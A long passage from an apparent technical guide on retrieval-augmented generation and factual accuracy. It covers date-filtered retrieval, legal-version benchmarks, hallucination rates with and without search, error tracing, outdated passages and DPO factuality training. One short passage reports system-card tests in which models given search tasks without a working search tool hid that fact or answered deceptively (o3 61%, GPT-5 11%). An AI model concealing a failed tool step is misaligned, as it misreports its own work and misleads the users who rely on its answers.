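The paper's headline gain of 15.7% is the relative increase from MPNet's 67.1% to the 77.7% that DeFuzzRAG reached with Llama 2, or 10.5 percentage points. MPNet is the fair comparison for the filter's effect because DeFuzzRAG also used MPNet to search. But a developer could get about seven of those points by switching to BGE, which is faster than any version of DeFuzzRAG. Chen and colleagues did not test the filter with BGE, so its benefit there is unknown.

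The small model needs some ability to reason about dates, since TinyLlama added only two points on vague passages. DeFuzzRAG performed worst on broad or seasonal expressions and best on questions that named a year or an event, with hit rates of about 87% and 90%. All of these figures measure which passages the search found, so the final answers may not have improved by as much.

For a collection with recorded dates, such as contracts, laws or price lists, filtering by those dates is better because it doesn't depend on a model's guess. DeFuzzRAG suits collections of ordinary prose, where nobody has recorded the dates and a wrong guess does less harm.

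### Retrieving the right version of a law

Statutes are a good test of date filtering because each version has an exact start date and using the wrong version can reverse the answer. Prior and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write 697 questions about German federal law. Two senior law students and a lawyer checked them and accepted 312.

For 115 of these questions, the law changed after November 1, 2024, which the study treats as the training cutoff of the models it tested. The case of the tenant who objects by email is one of them. The other 197 questions need an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful then, but an amendment that August would have allowed it. Of these 197 questions, 84 require several provisions at once.

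The researchers compared answers without documents, answers with web search, and answers from two retrieval systems built on a database of dated versions of the law. Both retrieval systems used a text pattern to extract the date from the question, then removed every version not in force on that date. One system then used embedding similarity to find the six closest chunks and gave the model the full paragraphs containing them. The other showed the model the law's table of contents and let it choose paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of questions with a fully correct legal outcome.

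| Questions and model | No documents | Web search | Date filter and similarity | Date filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after cutoff: GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Law changed after cutoff: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Older law, one provision: GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older law, one provision: Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
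| Older law, one provision: DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Older law, several provisions: GPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Older law, several provisions: Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Older law, several provisions: DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

For GPT-5.1, retrieval cut the share of wrong or missing outcomes on the newest law from 60% to 17%. This understates the gain in knowledge, because many questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, and a model can guess. Without documents, GPT-5.1 scored perfectly on applying the right version of the law for 14% of questions and on legal reasoning for none. With the date filter and similarity search, these shares rose to 75% and 50%.

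The scores without documents were probably a little too low, because the prompt asked models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient, even when no texts were provided. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions. It was right on only about 30% of those it attempted, so refusals explain only a small part of the gain.

Refusals also affect the comparison between models. GPT-5.2 declined 15 of the 113 older-law questions about a single provision when it had the table of contents, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined one. Of the questions each attempted, GPT-5.2 answered 84% correctly and Opus 82%.

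Web search was much less reliable. On questions about older law, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search than with no documents. With web search, all three models also scored an average of 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the facts of the case dated from before October 30, 2014 than they did on later cases. The retrieval systems with date filters showed no significant difference between earlier and later cases. This fits the idea that search engines mostly return the current text of a law, though old versions may also be hard to find online. The researchers had to use a privately run database because Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions.

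Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the date filter for a subset of questions, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the filter. The similarity search and the table of contents performed about equally well, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than having the right versions available.

The experiment was also easy for the filter because every question contained a date. Many real questions contain no date, and others contain several. The tenant's case mentions both the day of the notice and the day of the email. If the law had changed between the two, matching a text pattern could not have shown which date to use.

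A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. On a sample of 192 answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of a legal expert.

### How much search helps, and how much a better model helps

Laboratories publish error rates with and without web search in some of their system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. A new model often comes with a better search tool, so the effects of the model and the tool are easy to confuse. Separating them requires testing the old and new models on the same questions, each with search off and on.

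OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports all four for GPT-5's reasoning version and its predecessor, o3. The models answered open-ended questions from two public test sets. LongFact contains questions about concepts and particular people, places and things, and FActScore contains requests for biographies. The percentages below are the shares of factual claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

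| Test | o3, no search | o3, search | GPT-5, no search | GPT-5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, people, places and things | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Turning search on reduced o3's errors by 24%, 35% and 76% on the three tests, and GPT-5's by 36%, 43% and 73%. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 reduced errors by 81% to 85%, with or without search. Changing the model had a larger effect than search, although the two were fairly close on biographies, the third test. Search probably helped most there because biographies contain many small facts that appear only a few times in a model's training data.

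The size of the model effect depends heavily on the baseline, and o3 was a weak one. Without search, GPT-4o, an older model, made errors in only 0.9% and 1.1% of its claims on the two LongFact tests, slightly fewer than GPT-5. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, which quotes an article in Nature, reports the second of these results. It also reports that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of academic citations wrong, so low error rates on LongFact don't carry over to every kind of detail.

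A better model also won't necessarily answer more factual questions correctly without retrieval. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 got 54% right without web access and GPT-5 got 55%. Wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%, mostly because GPT-5 declined to answer some questions.

On real ChatGPT conversations with search on, GPT-5 made errors in 4.5% of its claims and o3 in 12.7%, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3 (7.2 against 7.7), so its lower error rate wasn't simply the result of saying less. Another language model did the grading, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time. That level of agreement is high enough to show a large difference between models, but too low to distinguish reliably between rates of 0.7% and 1.1%.

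For the next two models, by contrast, search seems to have reduced errors more than upgrading the model did. Samaa TV's *GPT-5.2 Released* gives error rates of 12.7% for GPT-5.1, 10.9% for GPT-5.2, and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with web access. Aigazine reports at least one major error in 8.8% of GPT-5.1 responses and 5.8% of GPT-5.2 responses. The matching 5.8% suggests that both sources use the same measure and that Aigazine's figures are for models with search on. If so, search reduced errors by 31% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for GPT-5.2, while upgrading from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 reduced them by 14% without search and 34% with it. GPT-5.2 also seems to have made better use of search.

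Error rates from different system cards are not comparable. In the August 2025 figures, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims in ChatGPT conversations with search were wrong, but Aigazine gives 1.1% for the same model in December. The prompts, the grader or the model version must have changed.

None of these tests separates questions by the date they concern. The closest result is in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing on made errors in fewer than 1% of its claims in each of five fields, including current events and legal questions. With web search, however, it reached the right outcome on only 47% of the questions about older law with a single provision. The measures are different, since an answer can contain many true claims and still reach the wrong conclusion. But a low error rate on everyday questions, most of which are presumably about the present,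 is little evidence of accuracy on questions set in the past.

OpenAI's more recent cards compare models without separating the effect of search. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The cards don't show how much of the improvement comes from what the models remember, how they search, how they read the results, or how often they decline to answer.

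The Astra card includes a test in which models got tasks that would normally need a search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this fact from its final message ten times as often as Astra. In a similar test a year earlier, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. A developer can guard against this without relying on the model by having the software record whether each search returned anything and show that to the user.

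## Errors that remain when the model has documents

A retrieval system can fail in four ways. The right document may be missing from the collection, the search may not return it, the returned passages may not contain the answer, or the model may give an answer that contradicts them. Better search won't fix this last kind of error, so developers should find out where errors arise before changing the system.

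### Tracing an error to its source

Suppose a system gives the wrong name for a company's chief executive. The developer first searches the collection for the right name by plain keyword, because the system's own embeddings may be at fault. If no document contains the name, the collection needs updating. If the system searches the web, the developer has to find out whether any page gave the right name on the day the question was asked.

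If the document exists, the developer checks whether it was in the prompt the model received. Checking the search results isn't enough, because a reranker may have dropped the passage afterwards. Then someone who doesn't know the answer tries to answer from the passages alone. If they can't, the passages are insufficient, often because chunking has separated a statement from its date or because two undated passages name different people. If they can, the error came from how the model used the passages.

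To test the diagnosis, the developer can replace the retrieved passages with the correct one, including its date, and ask again. If the error persists, better retrieval alone won't fix it. The developer should also rerun the original prompt several times, because some errors come and go. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

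Here is how 100 errors might divide (all figures are invented):

| Where the error arose | Errors | Right once the model had only the correct passage | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document had the answer | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| The search did not return the document | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| The passages left the question open | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| The passages settled the question, but the model answered differently | 28 | 16 | 12 |

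In 28 of the errors, the model already had the correct passage in its prompt. In the other 72, the documents or the search had failed to supply it. But 14 of those 72 persisted after the developer added the correct passage, so the model was also at fault, and repairing the search alone would not have corrected them. Of the 28 errors, 16 disappeared when the model was given only the correct passage, so the other passages in the prompt probably misled it.

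Supplying the right document can remove most errors if the document states the answer outright. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They scored the models by macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights the six ratings equally and has a maximum of 1. From memory, the models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely cited anything relevant. The best setup supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles and scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them.

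DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason over it. Their test was unlikely to show otherwise, because the summaries the models received came from the articles in which PolitiFact had rated the claims. Models do much worse when they have to choose between documents.

### Outdated passages next to current ones

In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a search returns old pages along with new ones. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, picked out sentences whose facts had changed, and had a language model write questions about the changes. For instance, after the basketball player Russell Westbrook moved from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets, the question of which team he plays for had both a current answer and an outdated one. The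 dataset has 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them to test three models from 2024.

The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last edited, and an instruction to prefer the newest information, so the models had the information they needed to answer. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the models expressed uncertainty.

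| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current passage and one similar passage without the answer | 93.2% right, 4.1% wrong | 90.3% right, 4.6% wrong | 79.8% right, 3.5% wrong |
| Current passage, then outdated one | 90.1% right, 6.2% wrong | 71.3% right, 15.8% wrong | 42.1% right, 34.3% wrong |
| Outdated passage, then current one | 75.1% right, 14.0% wrong | 63.7% right, 19.2% wrong | 70.0% right, 8.5% wrong |

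Irrelevant passages did little harm. Llama 70B's score fell by less than one percentage point when their number rose from one to six. A single outdated passage lowered it by between 3 and 18 points, depending on the order of the passages. The two Llama models did better with the current passage first, but Qwen did far better with it last, so a developer has to test the order on the model in use.

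Ouyang and colleagues also measured whether each model recognised the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated. Llama 70B answered wrongly 4% of the time when it judged both passages correctly and 73% of the time when it misjudged both. This is a correlation, but it suggests that many of the errors came from misjudging which passage was current, even though the prompt included the dates.

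Without recency weighting, the top five search results included a page with the outdated fact 88% of the time and one with the current fact 87% of the time. Weighting by recency lowered the rate for the outdated fact to 50%, but it also lowered the rate for the current fact to 70%, probably because it promoted recently edited pages on other subjects.

The outdated pages in this experiment were earlier versions of the same articles, so they were nearly identical to the current ones. Outdated pages on the open web differ more from current ones, which may make them easier to recognise. The models tested are also small and old by current standards.

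### Versions that are each right for their own period

The right version of a customs rule depends on the date in the question, as with German statutes. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules. The questions draw on 644 official documents from 1969 to 2025. These documents mix Bangla and English and mostly give dates in two calendars.

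Each model answered closed-book, then with up to ten clauses from an ordinary search by similarity, and then with the full documents behind the question. The last condition is the experiment of supplying the right document by hand, carried out on a large scale. These are the percentages of fully correct answers for two of the models:

| Task | GPT-5.2: closed-book | Search | Correct documents | Kimi K2.5: closed-book | Search | Correct documents |
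|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in one named document | 42 | 88 | 87 | 41 | 85 | 84 |
| Give the value in force on a date | 46 | 67 | 75 | 39 | 61 | 62 |
| Give the value after an interval, such as "three years later" | 11 | 32 | 60 | 10 | 28 | 50 |
| Put several changes in order | 26 | 31 | 66 | 24 | 30 | 67 |
| Answer despite a false statement in the prompt | 2 | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 28 |

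Search was the main obstacle when the model had to put changes in order, because the answer depends on several clauses and the task is impossible if search misses one. On questions about which value was in force on a given date, supplying the correct documents raised GPT-5.2's score by only 9 points, and a quarter of its answers were still wrong. A date filter might bring scores with search up to the scores with the correct documents, but it couldn't fix the errors that remained when the model had those documents.

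Across the benchmark's eight tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 35% closed-book, 57% with search and 68% with the correct documents, the highest average of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored one percentage point higher with search, but its scores on one task are more consistent with a sample of 50 questions than with the full 498.

On questions about one named document, models did slightly better with the short clauses from the search than with the full documents. The same was true of all nine models when they judged whether a statement about the rules was accurate. Some of the documents run to more than a hundred pages, so the relevant clause may have been hard to find. Developers who supply evidence by hand should therefore try the passage alone as well as the whole document. If the passage corrects the error and the document doesn't, the problem is probably the document's length.

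The judging task also shows why a test needs true statements as well as false ones. From memory, GPT-5.2 flagged 92% of the statements the researchers altered, but it judged only 59% of all statements correctly, which implies that it also rejected about three quarters of the accurate ones. With search, it flagged 96% of the altered statements and still rejected about 30% of the accurate ones. Even when it flagged an altered statement, it often failed to identify what was wrong. Across the nine models, search raised the average share of altered statements flagged to 94%, but the average score for identifying the change was only 58%.

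### When memory and document disagree

Retrieval can correct an outdated memory only if the model gives the document priority, but doing so causes errors when the document is wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this in *ClashEval*, using more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records. They altered the answers in the supporting documents, some slightly and some absurdly, and tested six leading models of the time. The models replaced a correct answer from memory with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, or when they had assigned their own answer a high probability.

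Sobhani and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to err in the other direction, following a confident answer from memory instead of the supplied text. Their experiment doesn't quite show this. The prompt included a false statement about the rules, so the conflict was between two supplied texts, and the models often failed to reject the false one. Even with the correct documents, no model got more than 28% of these questions fully right. The false statement is the most likely reason, since the same models did far better on other questions about versions. But the main results don't include a run of the same 116 questions without the false statement, and the strict scoring, which gives no marks for an answer with the wrong date, may also have lowered the scores.

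A developer can often tell whether a wrong answer came from the model's parametric memory or from a retrieved passage by asking the same question closed-book, without the passages. If the model gives the same wrong answer and no passage contains it, the error came from parametric memory. If a passage contains the wrong answer but the model doesn't give it closed-book, the passage is the likely source. If the wrong answer appears in both, the developer can remove the passage and see whether the error persists. Outdated answers will often fall into this last group, because the old pages that a search returns are the kind of text the model learned from.

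Telling a model to rely only on the documents it is given reduces errors from memory but makes a bad document more dangerous. This instruction suits a collection that the developer controls, such as a company's own contracts, better than the open web. Training can also change how a model treats its documents, with a similar trade-off.

### Passages that leave the question open

A passage can be current, relevant and accurate without answering the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. They found that larger models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well with sufficient text but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient. Gemma, a smaller model, answered about 10% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66% with insufficient ones.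 The related text apparently made it much more likely to attempt an answer.

The results in *HOH* were milder. When the search returned neither the current fact nor the outdated one, the models mostly expressed uncertainty, and they gave fewer wrong answers than when it returned only the outdated fact. The results may be milder because of the instructions or the kind of question. A developer can test for the problem by removing the passage with the answer and counting how often the model abstains.

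A passage can also become insufficient with age. A page from 2023 isn't enough to establish who runs a company in 2026, so the model should either find a newer source or give the answer with the page's date.

In a test by Full Fact, Gemini gave a precise answer based on insufficient figures. Asked on August 4 how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. As TRT Haber explains, the model had taken the total up to August 1, which was 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on August 1. The starting figure was only days old, so the model must have looked it up, but it lacked a total for the end of June or the number of arrivals on August 1.

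### Citations that do not support the claim

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. The tools searched databases of real legal documents, and their makers had advertised them as avoiding invented citations. The researchers found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of the answers. They counted both false statements about the law and statements that the cited source doesn't support, so an answer that linked to a real case could still count as a hallucination.

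A newer test found a lower figure for a different product, Google's AI Overviews. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the overviews' factual claims, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages. This test counted individual claims, while the earlier one counted whole answers. If each claim had a one-in-nine chance of lacking support and the failures were independent, an answer with ten claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 70% of the time.

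To check a citation, a developer has to find the statement in the source and see when it was true. In 2025, a BBC journalist asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, and the answer included the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The source cited for this claim was a BBC article from 2006. A developer who checked only whether the article supported the claim would have accepted the citation, although the claim was almost twenty years out of date.

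### News questions in everyday assistants

The bird flu answer comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. They judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them.

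That figure includes problems other than false answers. The most common significant issues concerned sources (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini accounted for much of the trouble with sources, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other assistants. All four had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

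Several assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope in late May, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The reasons seem to differ, so one repair would not fix all of these errors. Copilot cited a Wikipedia page about Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it had evidence against its claim but did not use it. ChatGPT cited an unrelated Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, perhaps because the journalists had started each question with a request to use their own organisation's sources where possible. ChatGPT's search had evidently failed, and Francis's name probably came from memory. Gemini cited no source for the name and advised the user to look for articles about Francis on the broadcaster's website.

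The EBU describes a Gemini answer that treated Donald Trump's second term as a possibility months after it had begun, even though the White House page the answer cited had the correct information. When a journalist asked Copilot who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it gave the 2024 results and left out the election held a month before the question.

The BBC's own tests showed signs of improvement. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were fairly small, at 362 and 237 answers, and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants.

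These assistants have changed a lot since then. When Full Fact tested chatbots in 2026, their answers were mostly accurate, but some chatbots still presented outdated information as current. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The answer alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek found an old page in a search or relied on its training data.

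### Search, refusals and false news stories

Giving an assistant a search tool can also make it attempt questions it would otherwise decline. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots with false claims circulating online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search for the increase, because it replaced refusals with answers drawn partly from unreliable sites.

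The chatbots also refuted the false claim more often. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, according to a press release from NewsGuard (2025). Among the prompts they answered, the share of false responses rose from about 26% to 35%. So roughly half of the overall 17-point increase in false responses would have happened if the chatbots had answered every prompt and been wrong as often as before. Bad sources could explain the rest, but the prompts that the chatbots used to decline may also have been harder.

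The audits are small, and their results vary widely from month to month. In June 2025, eleven chatbots gave 30 responses each, and 28% of the 330 responses contained false information (NewsGuard, 2025). NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a rate of 20% for July, and the rate rose to 35% in August. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports just over 28% for January 2026. Because the rate changed by 15 points between July and August, a comparison between two Augusts is weak evidence of a trend.

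The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran another test in July 2026, with better results. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. On average, the chatbots refuted the story about three quarters of the time.

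The tests differ too much to treat the change from 65% to 75% in a year as progress. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its audits also use prompts from the point of view of someone trying to spread the falsehood. A chatbot can fail such a prompt by complying with it, even if it would have answered a sincere question correctly. NewsGuard also tests claims in the month they are spreading, whereas some of NPR's stories were seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections that a search could find.

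NPR also tested fewer chatbots and left out some of the weakest. According to The Decoder, Inflection's Pi repeated false claims in 57% of its responses in August 2025 and Perplexity did so in 47%, but NPR tested neither. The Decoder's rates for five of the six chatbots NPR did test average 29%, which is already close to NPR's failure rate of about a quarter. However, NPR's strict scoring would have raised its failure rate. It counted muddled answers as failures, including one in which Meta AI repeated a false story and raised doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph.

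NPR's test has one advantage over the audits because it includes a comparison with ordinary search. The researchers counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the false story without challenging it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines by this measure, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to refute the story, while Google's usually refuted it.

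The quality of the available documents also seems to matter. NPR found that sites aligned with the three governments appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. It also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, who found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In those cases, the developer may have to restrict which sites the system can use, or have it abstain until a reliable source exists.

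## Training a model to prefer accurate answers

Because preference training changes a model's weights, any improvement remains when search is off and the prompt contains no documents. But the training signal comes from comparing answers, and a model can get better at ranking accurate answers above inaccurate ones while becoming less likely to give the accurate answer.

### From human comparisons to DPO

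In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample two answers to each of many prompts, ask people which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one score is higher by 1, that answer has a 73% chance. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from a fixed copy of the fine-tuned model, known as the reference model.

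Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. For any scoring rule, the model that best balances score against penalty has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In reverse, the formula gives the score that a model implies for each answer. This is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the model makes the answer than the reference model does, plus a constant. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. What remains is a loss that the developer can compute directly from a preference pair:

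$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_{\text{chosen}} - g_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here $g$ is an answer's gain, the natural logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the same logarithm under the reference model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two gains, and the pairs that the model still puts in the wrong order affect the weights most.

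In the pair about Tom Brady's team in 2020, the Buccaneers are the chosen answer and the Patriots are the rejected one. The table shows three possible states of the model with β = 0.1. The first row gives the starting probabilities, which are invented.

| Gain of chosen | Gain of rejected | Loss | Buccaneers | Patriots | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
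| +2 | −8 | 0.313 | 74% | 0.02% | 26% |
| −2 | −12 | 0.313 | 1.4% | Under 0.001% | 98.6% |

The last two rows have the same loss because the gap is 10 in both. In the second row, the model has become accurate. In the third, the right answer is about seven times less likely than at the start, and the model will almost always name a team other than the Buccaneers or the Patriots, so training would have turned an outdated answer into a confabulation. A test that compared only those two teams would still count this as a success, because the model ranks the Buccaneers far above the Patriots.

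### When the right answer becomes less likely

The third row is an extreme case, but the effect is common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. When they trained the smaller OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and "Yes" became much more likely.

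Their explanation is that similar answers have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity as an important cause, and reports that the chosen answers lose probability on test questions as well as on training questions. DPO has no direct way to stop the lost probability from going to a wrong answer outside the pair. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an answer that never appears in the pairs gets no preference signal. In the Brady example, nothing in the training data marks "Miami Dolphins" as a wrong answer.

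This is especially worrying for factual pairs, whose answers often differ only in a name or a year. Razin and colleagues recommend removing the pairs whose answers have the most similar representations. In their main experiment, where they trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, this worked better than adding an ordinary next-word loss on the chosen answers. For facts, though, removing the most similar pairs may discard the examples that teach the distinction the developer cares about, so adding the next-word loss may be more practical.

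*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested that combination on facts. Each pair consisted of the right answer to a question and a wrong answer that the model often gave to questions of the same kind. The results below are for the base version of Qwen3 4B on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and on a set of facts from Wikidata. "In top 50" is the share of questions for which the right answer was among the 50 candidates produced by a search for the model's most probable answers.

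| Training | PopQA: right | PopQA: in top 50 | Wikidata: right | Wikidata: in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 67.0% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 18.1% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| Next-word loss alone | 30.0% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 37.7% | 66.4% | 46.2% | 79.0% |

DPO alone reduced accuracy on PopQA and raised it on Wikidata, but on both sets the right answer dropped out of the top 50 for many questions. Adding the next-word loss fixed this. The researchers seem to have trained and tested on the same questions, so the table shows how well each method makes a model memorise facts, not whether it becomes more accurate on other questions.

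A developer can watch for displacement during training by recording the average probability the model gives to the chosen answers on held-out questions. If that probability falls while the loss improves, the next step is to check which answers the model now gives instead.

### Human choices and corrected labels

People who compare answers don't always know which one is true, and a confident, detailed answer can look better than a short one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses the capital of Australia as an example. An annotator may prefer a fluent sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". Training on that preference with DPO would make the model more likely to give the false answer.

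They started from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, with choices made by both people and models, and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or not. They also had a language model write false versions of true answers, and balanced the combinations of true and false answers. This left about 45,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO on this kind of data made five of seven models less accurate. For Qwen2 7B, the share of answers with noticeable factual errors rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. This is evidence that badly ordered pairs do harm, but the balancing may have made such pairs more common than in ordinary preference data.

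Their method, F-DPO, swaps the two answers wherever the chosen one is false and the rejected one is true. For pairs with one true and one false answer, it also subtracts a fixed amount, 100 in the main experiments, from the gap in the loss. With the β of 0.1 used above, a gap of 10 would then give a loss of 9 instead of 0.313, so training would keep pushing the two answers apart at almost full strength.

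Qwen3 8B's error rate was 42.4% before training and 30.2% after ordinary DPO. Swapping the mislabelled pairs alone reduced it to 28.0%, the subtraction alone to 15.0%, and the two together to 8.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the subtraction, which pushes the model harder on pairs that differ in accuracy. Six of the seven models made fewer errors after training, but Gemma 2 2B's error rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

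GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, counting an answer as an error if it scored below 5 out of 10. A model could therefore have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, as well as answers that are true. However, the grader's scores correlated with human judgements on a sample (r = 0.8). Results also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions whose multiple-choice questions have fixed answers and need no grader. Qwen2.5 14B's score on questions with one right option rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas with ordinary DPO it fell to 47.2%.

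### Checking each claim

Checking answers by hand is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography. Much of the later work stems from this paper because it made factual preference pairs without human labels.

Llama 1 7B wrote ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split every response into individual claims. In one version of the method, a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia, and a response's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The other version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama answered it 20 times. The share of those answers that matched the most common one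 measured Llama's confidence. Any two responses to the same prompt with different scores formed a pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred.

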